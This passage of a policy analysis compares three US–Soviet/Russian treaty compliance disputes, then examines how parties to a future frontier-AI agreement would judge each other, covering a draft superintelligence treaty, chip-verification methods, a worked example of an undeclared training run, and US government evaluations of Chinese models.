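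#### Why Moscow gave in

In a letter to President George H. W. Bush in September 1989, Gorbachev promised to take the radar down and asked for nothing in return. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it was a clear violation. He blamed the military and said the political leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues do not believe this account, because Shevardnadze had signed a memorandum in November 1987 with instructions for negotiating about the radar. The 1991 American report recorded that dismantling had begun.

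Koch and colleagues credit American firmness combined with Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. Their claim that the United States never compromised is nearly right. The exception is that in August 1988 the Americans wanted Moscow to blow up the foundations of the two main buildings as well, but by February 1990 they were prepared to let the foundations stay.

Gorbachev's reforms were probably necessary, since his predecessors had faced the same complaint and public finding and had offered nothing. But he defended the radar for more than four years, so reform alone does not explain why he gave it up without getting anything in return. The public finding helped make the radar hard to keep, because it united Congress around a demand that no Soviet leader who wanted START could ignore. The commission supplied a detailed Soviet explanation, which failed when outsiders tested it.

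It is harder to say whether the radar dispute had to last six years. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists that March, thought the two sides could negotiate a settlement in several ways. The administration did not try most of them. It was also defending its new plan for missile defences in space, which would have been incompatible with the ABM Treaty, and Podvig and Woolf note that the charge of Soviet cheating helped it answer the plan's opponents. A Soviet official could easily have suspected that Washington would rather have a violation to point to than see it remedied. But most of the settlements on offer before 1989 would have left a finished radar building, which a later Soviet government could have equipped and switched on.

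### The 9M729 missile, 2013 to 2019

The second dispute, over the INF Treaty, began privately. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and from 2010 to 2013 the American reports recorded no new issues under it. By then Russia had been testing the 9M729 cruise missile for several years, starting in 2008, according to an American under secretary of state whom Ford cites.

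| Date | In public | Between the governments |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Nothing | American officials raise the missile with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department reports a violation | President Obama writes to Putin and proposes talks |
| November 2016 | The finding stands | The Special Verification Commission holds its first session since 2003 |
| Late 2017 | American officials name the missile | The commission meets again, in December |
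| Late 2018 | American officials describe the tests and declare a material breach | Russia continues to deny the charge |
| January 2019 | Russia displays the missile's container and launcher | Talks in Geneva fail |
| February to August 2019 | The United States gives six months' notice and leaves the treaty | Russia keeps the missile |

Russia denied the charge throughout the roughly fourteen months before the United States published anything, so publication cannot explain the first denial, as it could not at Krasnoyarsk. But the governments waited three and a half years after the first complaint to use the commission their treaty had set up for such questions, so the case provides little evidence of how well the commission would have worked without publicity.

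#### A dispute about whether two missiles were the same

The commission might have been useful because the charge depended on technical details. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even to a long range, but the country could not then put the same missile on a mobile ground launcher. American officials concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range forbidden for ground-launched missiles, and afterwards from a mobile launcher to a shorter range. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests had used a different missile.

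To settle this, delegates would have had to compare the two sets of tests. The United States said it had told Russia enough to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf think it is virtually certain that Russia knew which one it meant. But they also conclude that the United States never released its proof that the two missiles were identical, either to Russia or to the public. It gave some of the evidence to NATO allies. Secrecy had also limited Graybeal's questions about a Soviet radar in 1975, but the problem was worse here because the whole case depended on secret evidence. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so there were no inspectors' reports to use instead.

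The Obama administration also seems to have made serious talks conditional on Russia's admitting a violation, even an accidental one. This is close to what the critics call prosecution. In the 1970s the Americans had accepted the removal of a net from a Soviet missile silo without any such admission. If the administration had asked only for a change in practice in 2014, Russia could at least have agreed without humiliating itself.

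Russia probably would not have agreed. Its officials had said openly since at least 2004, a decade before the State Department published its finding, that they wanted to end or change the treaty. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, four months before the finding, and relations were collapsing for reasons unrelated to cruise missiles. After the finding, Russia finished developing the missile, began full production and deployed several battalions.

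#### Counter-charges and the display of January 2019

Russia answered with three complaints of its own. It said that the target missiles in American missile defence tests were banned missiles, that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that American Mk-41 missile defence launchers in Europe could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Russia had raised the first two complaints as early as 2000 and 2001, though critics of public findings might see all three as retaliation.

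Russia's complaint about launchers was the most substantial, because American warships do fire Tomahawks from Mk-41 launchers. The United States insisted that its land-based launchers in Europe could not fire them. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a Mk-41 launcher in California. American officials said that the launchers in Europe had a different configuration, which may be true, but Russia had not been able to check. A joint commission could have arranged an exchange of visits in which Americans examined the Russian missile and Russians examined the launchers.

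Russia instead invited foreign military attachés and journalists to see the 9M729's container and launcher near Moscow on 23 January 2019. Officers said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the limit. The United States and several allies stayed away, and American officials objected that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at its container.

They were right, because a missile's range depends on its fuel, engine and flight tests, which a visitor to an exhibition cannot see. The members of Congress who went to Krasnoyarsk in 1987, by contrast, could see where the radar stood and which way it faced, and those two facts decided most of the case. Russia's display of the missile might have started an honest technical exchange, but Russia offered it ten days before the American deadline for returning to compliance and did not offer to destroy the missile.

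#### What the finding achieved

The finding did not lead Russia to change the missile, but it affected who was blamed for the end of the treaty. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers supported the conclusion that Russia was in material breach. European governments had a strong interest in keeping the treaty because the missiles it banned could reach them but not the continental United States. Without several years of public findings and private briefings, many of these governments might have blamed Washington for leaving.

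The commission's two sessions produced no public result. By the second session, President Trump was in office, and his administration was much more sceptical of arms control than Obama's. Podvig and Woolf conclude that by then neither government was in a position to defend the treaty.

### New START, 2020 to 2026

In the third dispute, over New START, the commission stopped meeting before the United States published any accusation. Both channels had worked fairly well for the treaty's first ten years. American reports repeatedly found Russia in compliance, and delegates discussed what the State Department called implementation questions privately in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. From 2018 Russia said publicly that it could not confirm that the United States had properly converted some American bombers and submarine missile launchers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons.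 Both sides kept attending the commission despite each other's public statements.

The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When the Americans tried to resume inspections that summer, Russia announced on 8 August that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection. It said that Western sanctions affecting visas and flights would stop its own inspectors from reaching the United States. American officials denied this.

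The commission was the obvious place to discuss visas and flights. Its delegates had last met in October 2021 and were due to meet in Cairo from 29 November 2022. Russia postponed the session the day before it was to begin and did not propose a new date. Russian officials said the Americans wanted to talk only about inspections and were ignoring Russian priorities. They also referred to the war in Ukraine.

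The State Department published its findings two months later, on 31 January 2023, in its annual January report to Congress on New START, so the timing was partly due to the reporting schedule. The department found that Russia had broken its duties to allow inspections and to convene the commission, and said that Russia could return to compliance by doing both. This demand was much milder than the ones over Krasnoyarsk and the 9M729, because Russia did not have to destroy anything or admit to anything.

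#### Did the finding lead to the suspension?

Three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The timing seems to favour the critics, and Putin also used the public accusation as part of his justification. After the American finding, NATO had publicly called on Russia to allow inspections again. In his speech on 21 February, Putin quoted this demand and called it absurd because, in his account, the West was helping Ukraine attack the bases of Russia's nuclear bombers.

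The American finding probably did not cause Russia to suspend the treaty. Russia had refused inspections and abandoned the Cairo session before the report existed, when the United States had complained only through diplomatic channels, and the war better explains both decisions. With the suspension, Russia also stopped sending the data and notifications it had continued to provide through the first year of the war. A government that wanted to punish Washington for arming Ukraine could have done this without any finding, but the finding may have affected the timing.

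The finding did not persuade Russia to come back either. It gave the United States a formal basis for withholding its own data in return, and the Senate learned from it what had gone wrong. The commission could do even less, because Russia would not attend. The case supports neither the advocates of publicity nor the critics.

The American complaint about the session Russia missed in 2022 is less persuasive because the Pentagon had once considered doing the same. In 1988 its list of possible responses to the Soviet Union's illegal Krasnoyarsk radar included refusing to attend the second of the two commission sessions required that year. The Pentagon acknowledged that this would be inconsistent with American obligations unless it counted as a proportionate response to the Soviet violation. Russia, by contrast, was objecting to sanctions and to military aid for Ukraine, neither of which broke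 New START.

New START would have expired on 5 February 2026 even if inspections had resumed, because the parties had used its only permitted extension in 2021. The two channels might have affected whether a new treaty was ready to replace it. Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that the day after the treaty expired, a senior American official blamed Russia and China for the situation and said that the United States could expand its nuclear forces if the president ordered it.

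### How far three disputes can settle the argument

In all three cases the accused government denied the charge or stopped cooperating before the United States published a finding. This counts against the idea that publicity makes a cooperative partner stubborn. Critics can answer that the United States did not keep the disputes private for long. It waited about six months over Krasnoyarsk, fourteen months over the 9M729 and six months over New START inspections, while the question of the unfamiliar Soviet silos in the 1970s took almost four years to close.

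The critics have a stronger case about how public accusations affected the accuser. After the American government declared a violation, its officials demanded more and became less willing to negotiate. They refused to negotiate about the radar in 1988, and they wanted an admission about the missile in 2014. Publishing a finding did not make either position necessary, as the modest demands of January 2023 show, but a president who has told Congress that a violation is serious will find it hard to accept a partial remedy.

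A fourth case, which never became a public dispute, shows the benefits and drawbacks of keeping a disagreement private. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, a missile with several warheads that was essentially the same as the single-warhead Topol-M. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type, but Russia declared the RS-24 a new type. New types had to look different so that inspectors could recognise them, and the RS-24 did not. Delegates in START's joint commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers with paint or something similar and attach a red box to the missile's container.

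According to Podvig and Woolf, both governments seem to have known that the missile could count as a violation, and the United States never accused Russia of one. The arrangement kept the treaty running until it expired and let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. If the State Department had first published a finding of a violation, no president could have defended a red box as the remedy. Whether the arrangement was a wise compromise or a concession depends on how much those warheads mattered.

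The RS-24 dispute also shows how the choice of cases affects the result. Disputes that reach both channels tend to be the ones that private talks have failed to settle, so comparing only those cases makes consultation look less effective than it is.

Political change also makes it impossible to tell from these three disputes how much a finding affected the outcome and how much relations between the governments did. The Soviet concession came while Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West, and the two failures came as Russia was seizing Crimea and then fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine. None of the three involved a reforming government that faced only private complaints, or a hostile one that gave way to public pressure.

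Podvig and Woolf's explanation that political commitment decides the outcome fits these cases. The explanation would be circular if the only sign of commitment were that the parties reached a settlement, but here there is some independent evidence. Gorbachev was pursuing other arms treaties well before he gave up the radar, and Russian officials were talking about leaving the INF Treaty well before anyone accused Russia of breaking it. This suggests that a finding of violation had leverage over a government that wanted further agreements, but very little over one that was already tired of the existing treaty.

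## The argument that parties to an AI agreement would judge each other

The disputes over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the 9M729 missile and New START inspections arose under treaties that each had written limits and a commission for discussing disputes. Governments have no comparable agreement on advanced AI, so the claim that parties to one would judge each other is a prediction. It depends on assumptions about how major powers behave, which can be partly tested against the arms control record and the published draft agreements.

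### AI agreements in December 2026

No binding international agreement limits the development of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit how capable a system may be.

The agreements between the United States and China on AI have mostly been agreements to talk. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that at a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and planned a first dialogue for November. When the leaders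 met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said in a television interview that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and later in the same interview that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. An AI system that decided by itself to jam a single radar would break the first version but probably not the second. Bessent did not mention a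 body that could decide which version the leaders had meant.

Britain has a broader proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the British presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
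- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs American and Chinese support. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that American support will be hard to get.

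Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Four of its staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) published a complete draft treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

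### The argument and its three possible conclusions

The argument has four premises:

1. No major power will let a joint body rule against it.
2. Each major power will collect intelligence on the others.
3. Some questions will stay unresolved in the joint body.
4. Legislatures, allies or publics will demand an answer.

The conclusion that the parties will judge for themselves could mean that governments will form private judgements, publish findings or act on their own. The premises support some of these readings better than others.

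A government needs little more than intelligence reports to judge privately whether a rival is cheating. If its analysts watch the rival's data centres, it will form a view even when the joint body works well. It will need that view to decide what to ask in the joint body, as President Ford's advisers did before the United States pressed the Soviet Union about its SA-5 radar in 1975.

A government is more likely to publish a finding if someone demands an answer, but it can answer in a secret briefing or stay silent, as the United States did over Russia's RS-24 missile.

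The four premises do not establish that a government will act on its judgement. Reagan, for example, continued to observe the ABM Treaty after accusing Moscow of breaking it. To predict unilateral action, one must also assume that the violation is dangerous, the accuser can do something about it, and waiting would be worse. Scher and colleagues believe all three are true of superintelligence, so their draft allows parties to use force.

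### How the draft agreement divides the work

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a declared facility open to inspectors. The draft would also restrict research that could make powerful AI much cheaper to train.

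A Coalition Technical Body would collect each country's register of chips, coordinate monitoring and pause training runs that looked dangerous. It would have its own staff and a director-general, which makes it a third-party body. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would oversee it. The Council resembles a joint commission, because its members represent governments and decide by consensus. It would appoint and could dismiss the director-general, and either member could veto any of the technical body's decisions.

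The United States and China would also each run an "independent verification effort", using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it received or produced, unfiltered. The draft therefore gives each country an explicit right to judge compliance privately. This is weak evidence for the argument, because no government has negotiated the clause. The drafters included it because they assumed that neither country would rely on anyone else's analysis.

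The draft copies the ABM Treaty's promise not to interfere with national technical means, but defines them to include cyber capabilities as well as satellites and signals collection. The clause protects only methods consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, and governments disagree about how those principles apply to cyber espionage. It is therefore unclear whether China would break the agreement by expelling American hackers who had entered a Chinese data centre to see what its chips were doing. The United States and China could easily have a dispute like the one over how much Soviet encryption SALT II allowed.

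A party with a concern would notify the other party, the director-general and the Council. The other party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar reply, and START allowed seven for urgent concerns. The Standing Consultative Commission had no deadline, so these deadlines are an improvement, but a prompt answer can still be useless. The Soviet commissioner answered the American complaint about Krasnoyarsk by calling it groundless, which he could have done within five days.

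### When the accused has a vote

A complaining party that was not satisfied with the clarification could ask the Executive Council for a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Council approved, the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

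The Council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and the draft does not require an accused member to stand aside. If the United States suspected China of hiding a data centre, inspectors could go there only if China agreed. China would also have to agree before the Council could rule that it had broken the agreement or call for sanctions against it. If the two powers suspected Brazil, they could order an inspection and rule against it, and Brazil would have no vote. Any country that later joined the Council could also block action against itself and its allies.

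Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most important rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Nobody knows how well this rule would work against a major power, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

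The draft treats disagreement differently depending on what the two countries are deciding:

| Decision | Who must agree | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
| Transfer chipmaking equipment to another party | Executive Council | The transfer does not happen |
| Keep an emergency change to a limit beyond 30 days | Executive Council | The change lapses |
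| Inspect a suspected site | Executive Council | No inspection takes place |
| Rule that a party has broken the agreement | Executive Council | There is no ruling |
| Use force against a suspected violation | The acting party alone | The action can go ahead |

A Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized American training run by refusing to sign the approval, without accusing anyone. The draft therefore favours caution when parties disagree about declared AI work. The Security Council used a similar rule in the Iran deal, where sanctions returned unless members agreed to keep them lifted. The draft does not extend this rule to suspected sites, where disagreement favours the accused. It could have let an inspection go ahead unless the Council agreed to cancel it.

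This part of the draft supports the premise that major powers will not let a joint body rule against them, but again only by showing what the drafters thought the two powers would accept. It also makes unresolved questions more likely, because either power can keep a complaint about itself open indefinitely.

### Protective Actions

The draft's Article XII lets a single party take "Protective Actions" against any country, inside or outside the agreement, that is breaking the main limits in order to build superintelligence. These actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting party would need credible evidence, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, it would have to try other measures first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

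An accuser would not have to show what the accused country intended. Under the draft's definitions, the parties "assume" that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits is aimed at superintelligence. An accuser with credible evidence of an illegal training run could therefore treat it as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the developer only wanted a better translation system.

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for replies will persuade parties to wait for a ruling before they use force. This could work if the accused were a country outside the Council. But if the accused were the United States or China, it could veto the ruling, so the accuser would have little reason to wait. The draft requires the accused's consent for an inspection but not for an air strike, although an inspection is less dangerous and might show that the accusation was wrong.

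The Council would review each Protective Action afterwards, but the United States and China could each block an unfavourable verdict on their own actions. The parties would also promise not to retaliate against actions that met the conditions, but a government that believed it was innocent would probably decide that an attack on its data centres did not meet them.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would describe a training run as an armed attack. International law also prohibits the use of force in countermeasures, the usual remedy for a broken treaty.

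The acting party would have to issue a public statement when it began the action, or as soon as security allowed, identifying the activities and assets it was targeting and saying what would make it stop. This is the only public accusation the draft requires one government to make against another. With the American compliance reports, by contrast, officials published findings regularly and usually took no action that other countries would notice. Publishing a finding earlier would give allies and legislators time to question the evidence before an attack, which is a good reason for any agreement that allows force to require it.

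A party that believed its rival was cheating would also find it hard to leave. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, after which a country could build what it liked. Under the draft, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and meanwhile surrender or disable all its larger groups of AI chips. It could still be a target for Protective Actions afterwards. An honest party would therefore lose the use of those chips to leave an agreement that its rival was breaking, which makes force or open defiance more tempting than withdrawal.

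### Do international bodies already rule against states?

Critics of the first premise can point out that international bodies already make findings against governments. WTO panels rule against the United States and China. In June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 19 to 3 to find that Iran was not complying with its nuclear safeguards obligations. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons have concluded that Syrian forces carried out several chemical attacks. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Executive Council can decide important matters by a two-thirds majority, so each has legally accepted that it could be outvoted.

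The premise is too strong, but a narrower version holds. The security findings in these examples were all against weaker states. When a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the chemical weapons organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent but did not say who was responsible. It was the British government that accused Russia. Major powers seem willing to join a body that might rule against them when they have little to lose, as most did with chemical weapons by the 1990s. They are less likely to join one that covers a technology they expect to decide their relative strength. In the interview about the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

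Third-party findings also don't replace private judgement. Scher and colleagues note that governments gave the nuclear agency some of the intelligence that led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Those governments had suspicions of their own before the agency reached a conclusion. But a trusted third-party finding could reduce the need for governments to publish their own. Britain, France and Germany relied on the agency's reports when they restored sanctions on Iran, which made their case easier to believe.

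### How many parties could judge?

The premise about intelligence almost certainly holds for the United States and China, though even the best agencies might miss a small data centre. Most other countries lack the satellites and spies to investigate a suspected AI violation themselves. The draft would widen this gap by guaranteeing only the two powers unfiltered access to the technical body's information. Other countries would largely have to decide whether to believe Washington or Beijing.

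Better verification technology could change this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
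- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They consider national intelligence well established and think one country could possibly gather it alone, but outsiders would find it harder to verify. Monitoring devices that several governments had examined and approved could give Brazil or Britain the same evidence as the United States, which would weaken the case for judgements based on secret sources. But many of these devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on people and intelligence agencies.

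Baker and colleagues are also more cautious than Scher and colleagues about enforcement. They warn about verification tools that double as enforcement tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues mention, as an option outside their draft, switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chips. With these switches, one country's mistaken judgement could destroy billions of dollars' worth of hardware before anyone else had seen the evidence.

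### Could clearer rules leave fewer questions open?

Good drafting might prevent many disputes from reaching deadlock. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits help because countries cannot argue over the meaning of a number as they can over a vague phrase. One of their examples, the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, supports this argument poorly, because both governments accepted the number but still disagreed about how to measure whether a test exceeded it.

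The draft closes some loopholes in measuring training runs, for instance by specifying how to count operations at different numerical precisions. Its rules on research are less exact. They cover work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or "significantly increase" a system's abilities, and American and Chinese scientists could disagree in good faith about whether a new training method did either.

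Baker and colleagues mention the more promising approach of treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The parties would then not have to prove what was inside a closed building. Under New START, the State Department could find Russia in violation for refusing inspections without knowing how many warheads Russia had deployed, but the finding did not get inspections restarted.

Progress in AI may give the parties new questions to judge. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing systems were probably not capable enough to contribute much to developing superintelligence. They therefore concentrated on training, which is easier to monitor than the use of a finished system. In November 2026 Burnham warned that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. If so, each party would have to judge whether the other was using its permitted systems for forbidden research,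 and two honest inspectors could disagree.

A joint body also needs delegates who can discuss such questions with each other. For the US-China talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

### Who would demand a public answer?

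The US Congress demanded the compliance reports. China has no independent legislature that could force its government to publish anything, so the premise about public demand cannot apply to both countries in the same way.

Governments also publish accusations without being required to. The Soviet Union answered Reagan's first report within a week, and China publishes its own report on American compliance with WTO rules. If the United States accused China of breaking an AI agreement, China would probably publish accusations of its own. It would write them for foreign governments and could choose when to release them. The United States would likely publish findings regularly and China occasionally, often in reply.

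Even the American half of this prediction is uncertain. The reporting law covers arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament, and officials could argue that an agreement on commercial AI systems was none of these. Congress could remove the doubt when it approved the agreement, but only if the president asked for its approval. The law also does not guarantee a published judgment, since no 2026 report appears to have been published. Allies may not insist on publication, since American officials gave NATO governments evidence about the 9M729 missile in private.

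### Agreements without a joint body

The argument assumes that an AI agreement would have a joint body, but the first agreements may not have one. Scher and colleagues outline a possible path to their treaty that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. The next steps would be secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. The Executive Council would come only several stages later. The Shenzhen understanding and the planned incident channel resemble the early steps on this path.

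The Manchester Compact could have a similar gap. Burnham's plan calls for independent experts to check developers, but his announcement does not explain what would happen if one government thought another was protecting a careless developer. The experts might also disagree. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

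If governments adopt agreements of this kind, they will have to judge each other's conduct because no other body is assigned to do it. In American terms, these would be questions of adherence, which a government could raise through the incident channel or in a published accusation.

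## A suspected AI violation worked through under three sets of rules

Suppose that an agreement on advanced AI bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. One government's intelligence agencies begin to suspect that another party is carrying out such a run in an undeclared building. The accuser may have less than a month to respond.

### The size and speed of the run

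Assume that the building holds 1,000 chips and that each performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is roughly 40 per cent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The arithmetic is short:

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^17 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

An H100 draws up to about 700 watts. Including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, each chip needs one to two kilowatts, so the building needs one to two megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes. The chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give.

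| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the most the draft allows outside declared sites) | About 5 years | 16 to 32 kilowatts |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 to 2 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 to 20 megawatts |

The suspected run is small by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. The same 1,000 chips would need four to five months to train either model.

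Missile fields and radars gave governments much more time. The Soviet Union took years to build the Krasnoyarsk radar, and it argued with the United States about the radar for six years before anyone had switched it on. Missile silos stay where they are, so an analyst who misses one in this month's satellite images can look again next month.

An annual report would come far too late. If the run began on 1 January 2027, it would end on 30 January, but the American report on 2027 would not be due until 15 April 2028. By then the same chips could have completed 15 more runs of the same size. A late finding is also harder to remedy. The Soviet Union could tear down a radar in front of witnesses, but a government that promised to delete a finished model's files could hardly prove that no copy remained.

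### What each kind of evidence could establish

The accuser has to show that the chips exist, that they are in the building, that they are training a model and that the training exceeds the limit. No single kind of evidence is likely to prove all four.

Chip sales records are a good place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect governments to get more reliable results from tracking chips than from searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and chips are more directly tied than buildings to the activity an agreement would limit. Records could show that 1,000 chips went to a buyer who can't show that it still has them. That would be good evidence that somebody could carry out a training run, but not that one is taking place.

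Satellite images could show construction, cooling equipment and electrical connections. They would be most useful for very large sites, but images of a one- or two-megawatt building would probably be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Electricity data could show that a building had drawn a steady 1.5 megawatts since a particular date, which would fit either 1,000 busy chips or a small factory. Scher and Thiergart think that even at a known data centre, it would be difficult to tell from measurements such as power use whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions. They consider it more feasible if inspectors can see the code for a while, because the inspectors could then learn which measurements go with each kind of work.

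People who work on the run could explain what the chips are doing, who ordered the work and when it began. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Their doubt matters more here because they were considering projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a month's work on 1,000 chips would probably involve fewer people.

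An innocent party can offer stronger evidence by accounting for its chips' time. The suspected run needs about 694,000 chip-hours, meaning hours of work by one chip. A declared site with 2,000 chips has about 1.39 million chip-hours in 29 days. If the owner can prove what the chips did for 90 per cent of that time, only about 139,000 chip-hours remain, a fifth of what the run needs. Inspectors could check the owner's records by repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computers "a tall order" and think most verification methods still need years of development, though they believe physical inspections can often be used instead.

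The accuser's case would be strongest if sales records, electricity data and an informant had independently led analysts to the same building. If analysts checked the building's electricity use only because the informant had named it, the match between the two would be weaker evidence. The 1,000 undeclared chips would be the easiest violation to prove, because an inspector could count them.

### How the United States judges Chinese AI now

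The American government already publishes judgements about Chinese AI, both technical assessments and accusations of misconduct. No treaty sets limits for Chinese developers or gives China a commission where it could respond.

#### Tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models for the American government. NIST says the centre's official tasks include assessing the capabilities of "adversary" AI systems. Politicians present the results of this technical work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the centre's 2025 study of DeepSeek's models a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reported.

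DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the best American models. CAISI tested the model in April 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the gap at about eight months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

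CAISI took some sensible precautions against bias. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Anyone can download V4 and repeat the public tests, but outsiders cannot repeat PortBench.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were only four to seven months behind in cyber skills. This is a partial check on CAISI's figure, which covers five subjects. The narrower gap does not contradict that figure, but it shows how much the estimate depends on what a government decides to measure.

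The two institutes also jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its release in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, longer than the suspected training run would last. The wording of that assessment resembled the graded language of the old arms control reports. NIST (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a model that "appears potentially more robust" against some kinds of attack than other Chinese models.

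Such tests could not show how much computing a developer had used. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a strong model does not prove that a training run exceeded the limit. Testers also need access to the finished model, and a government that had trained one illegally would be unlikely to grant it.

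#### The distillation accusations

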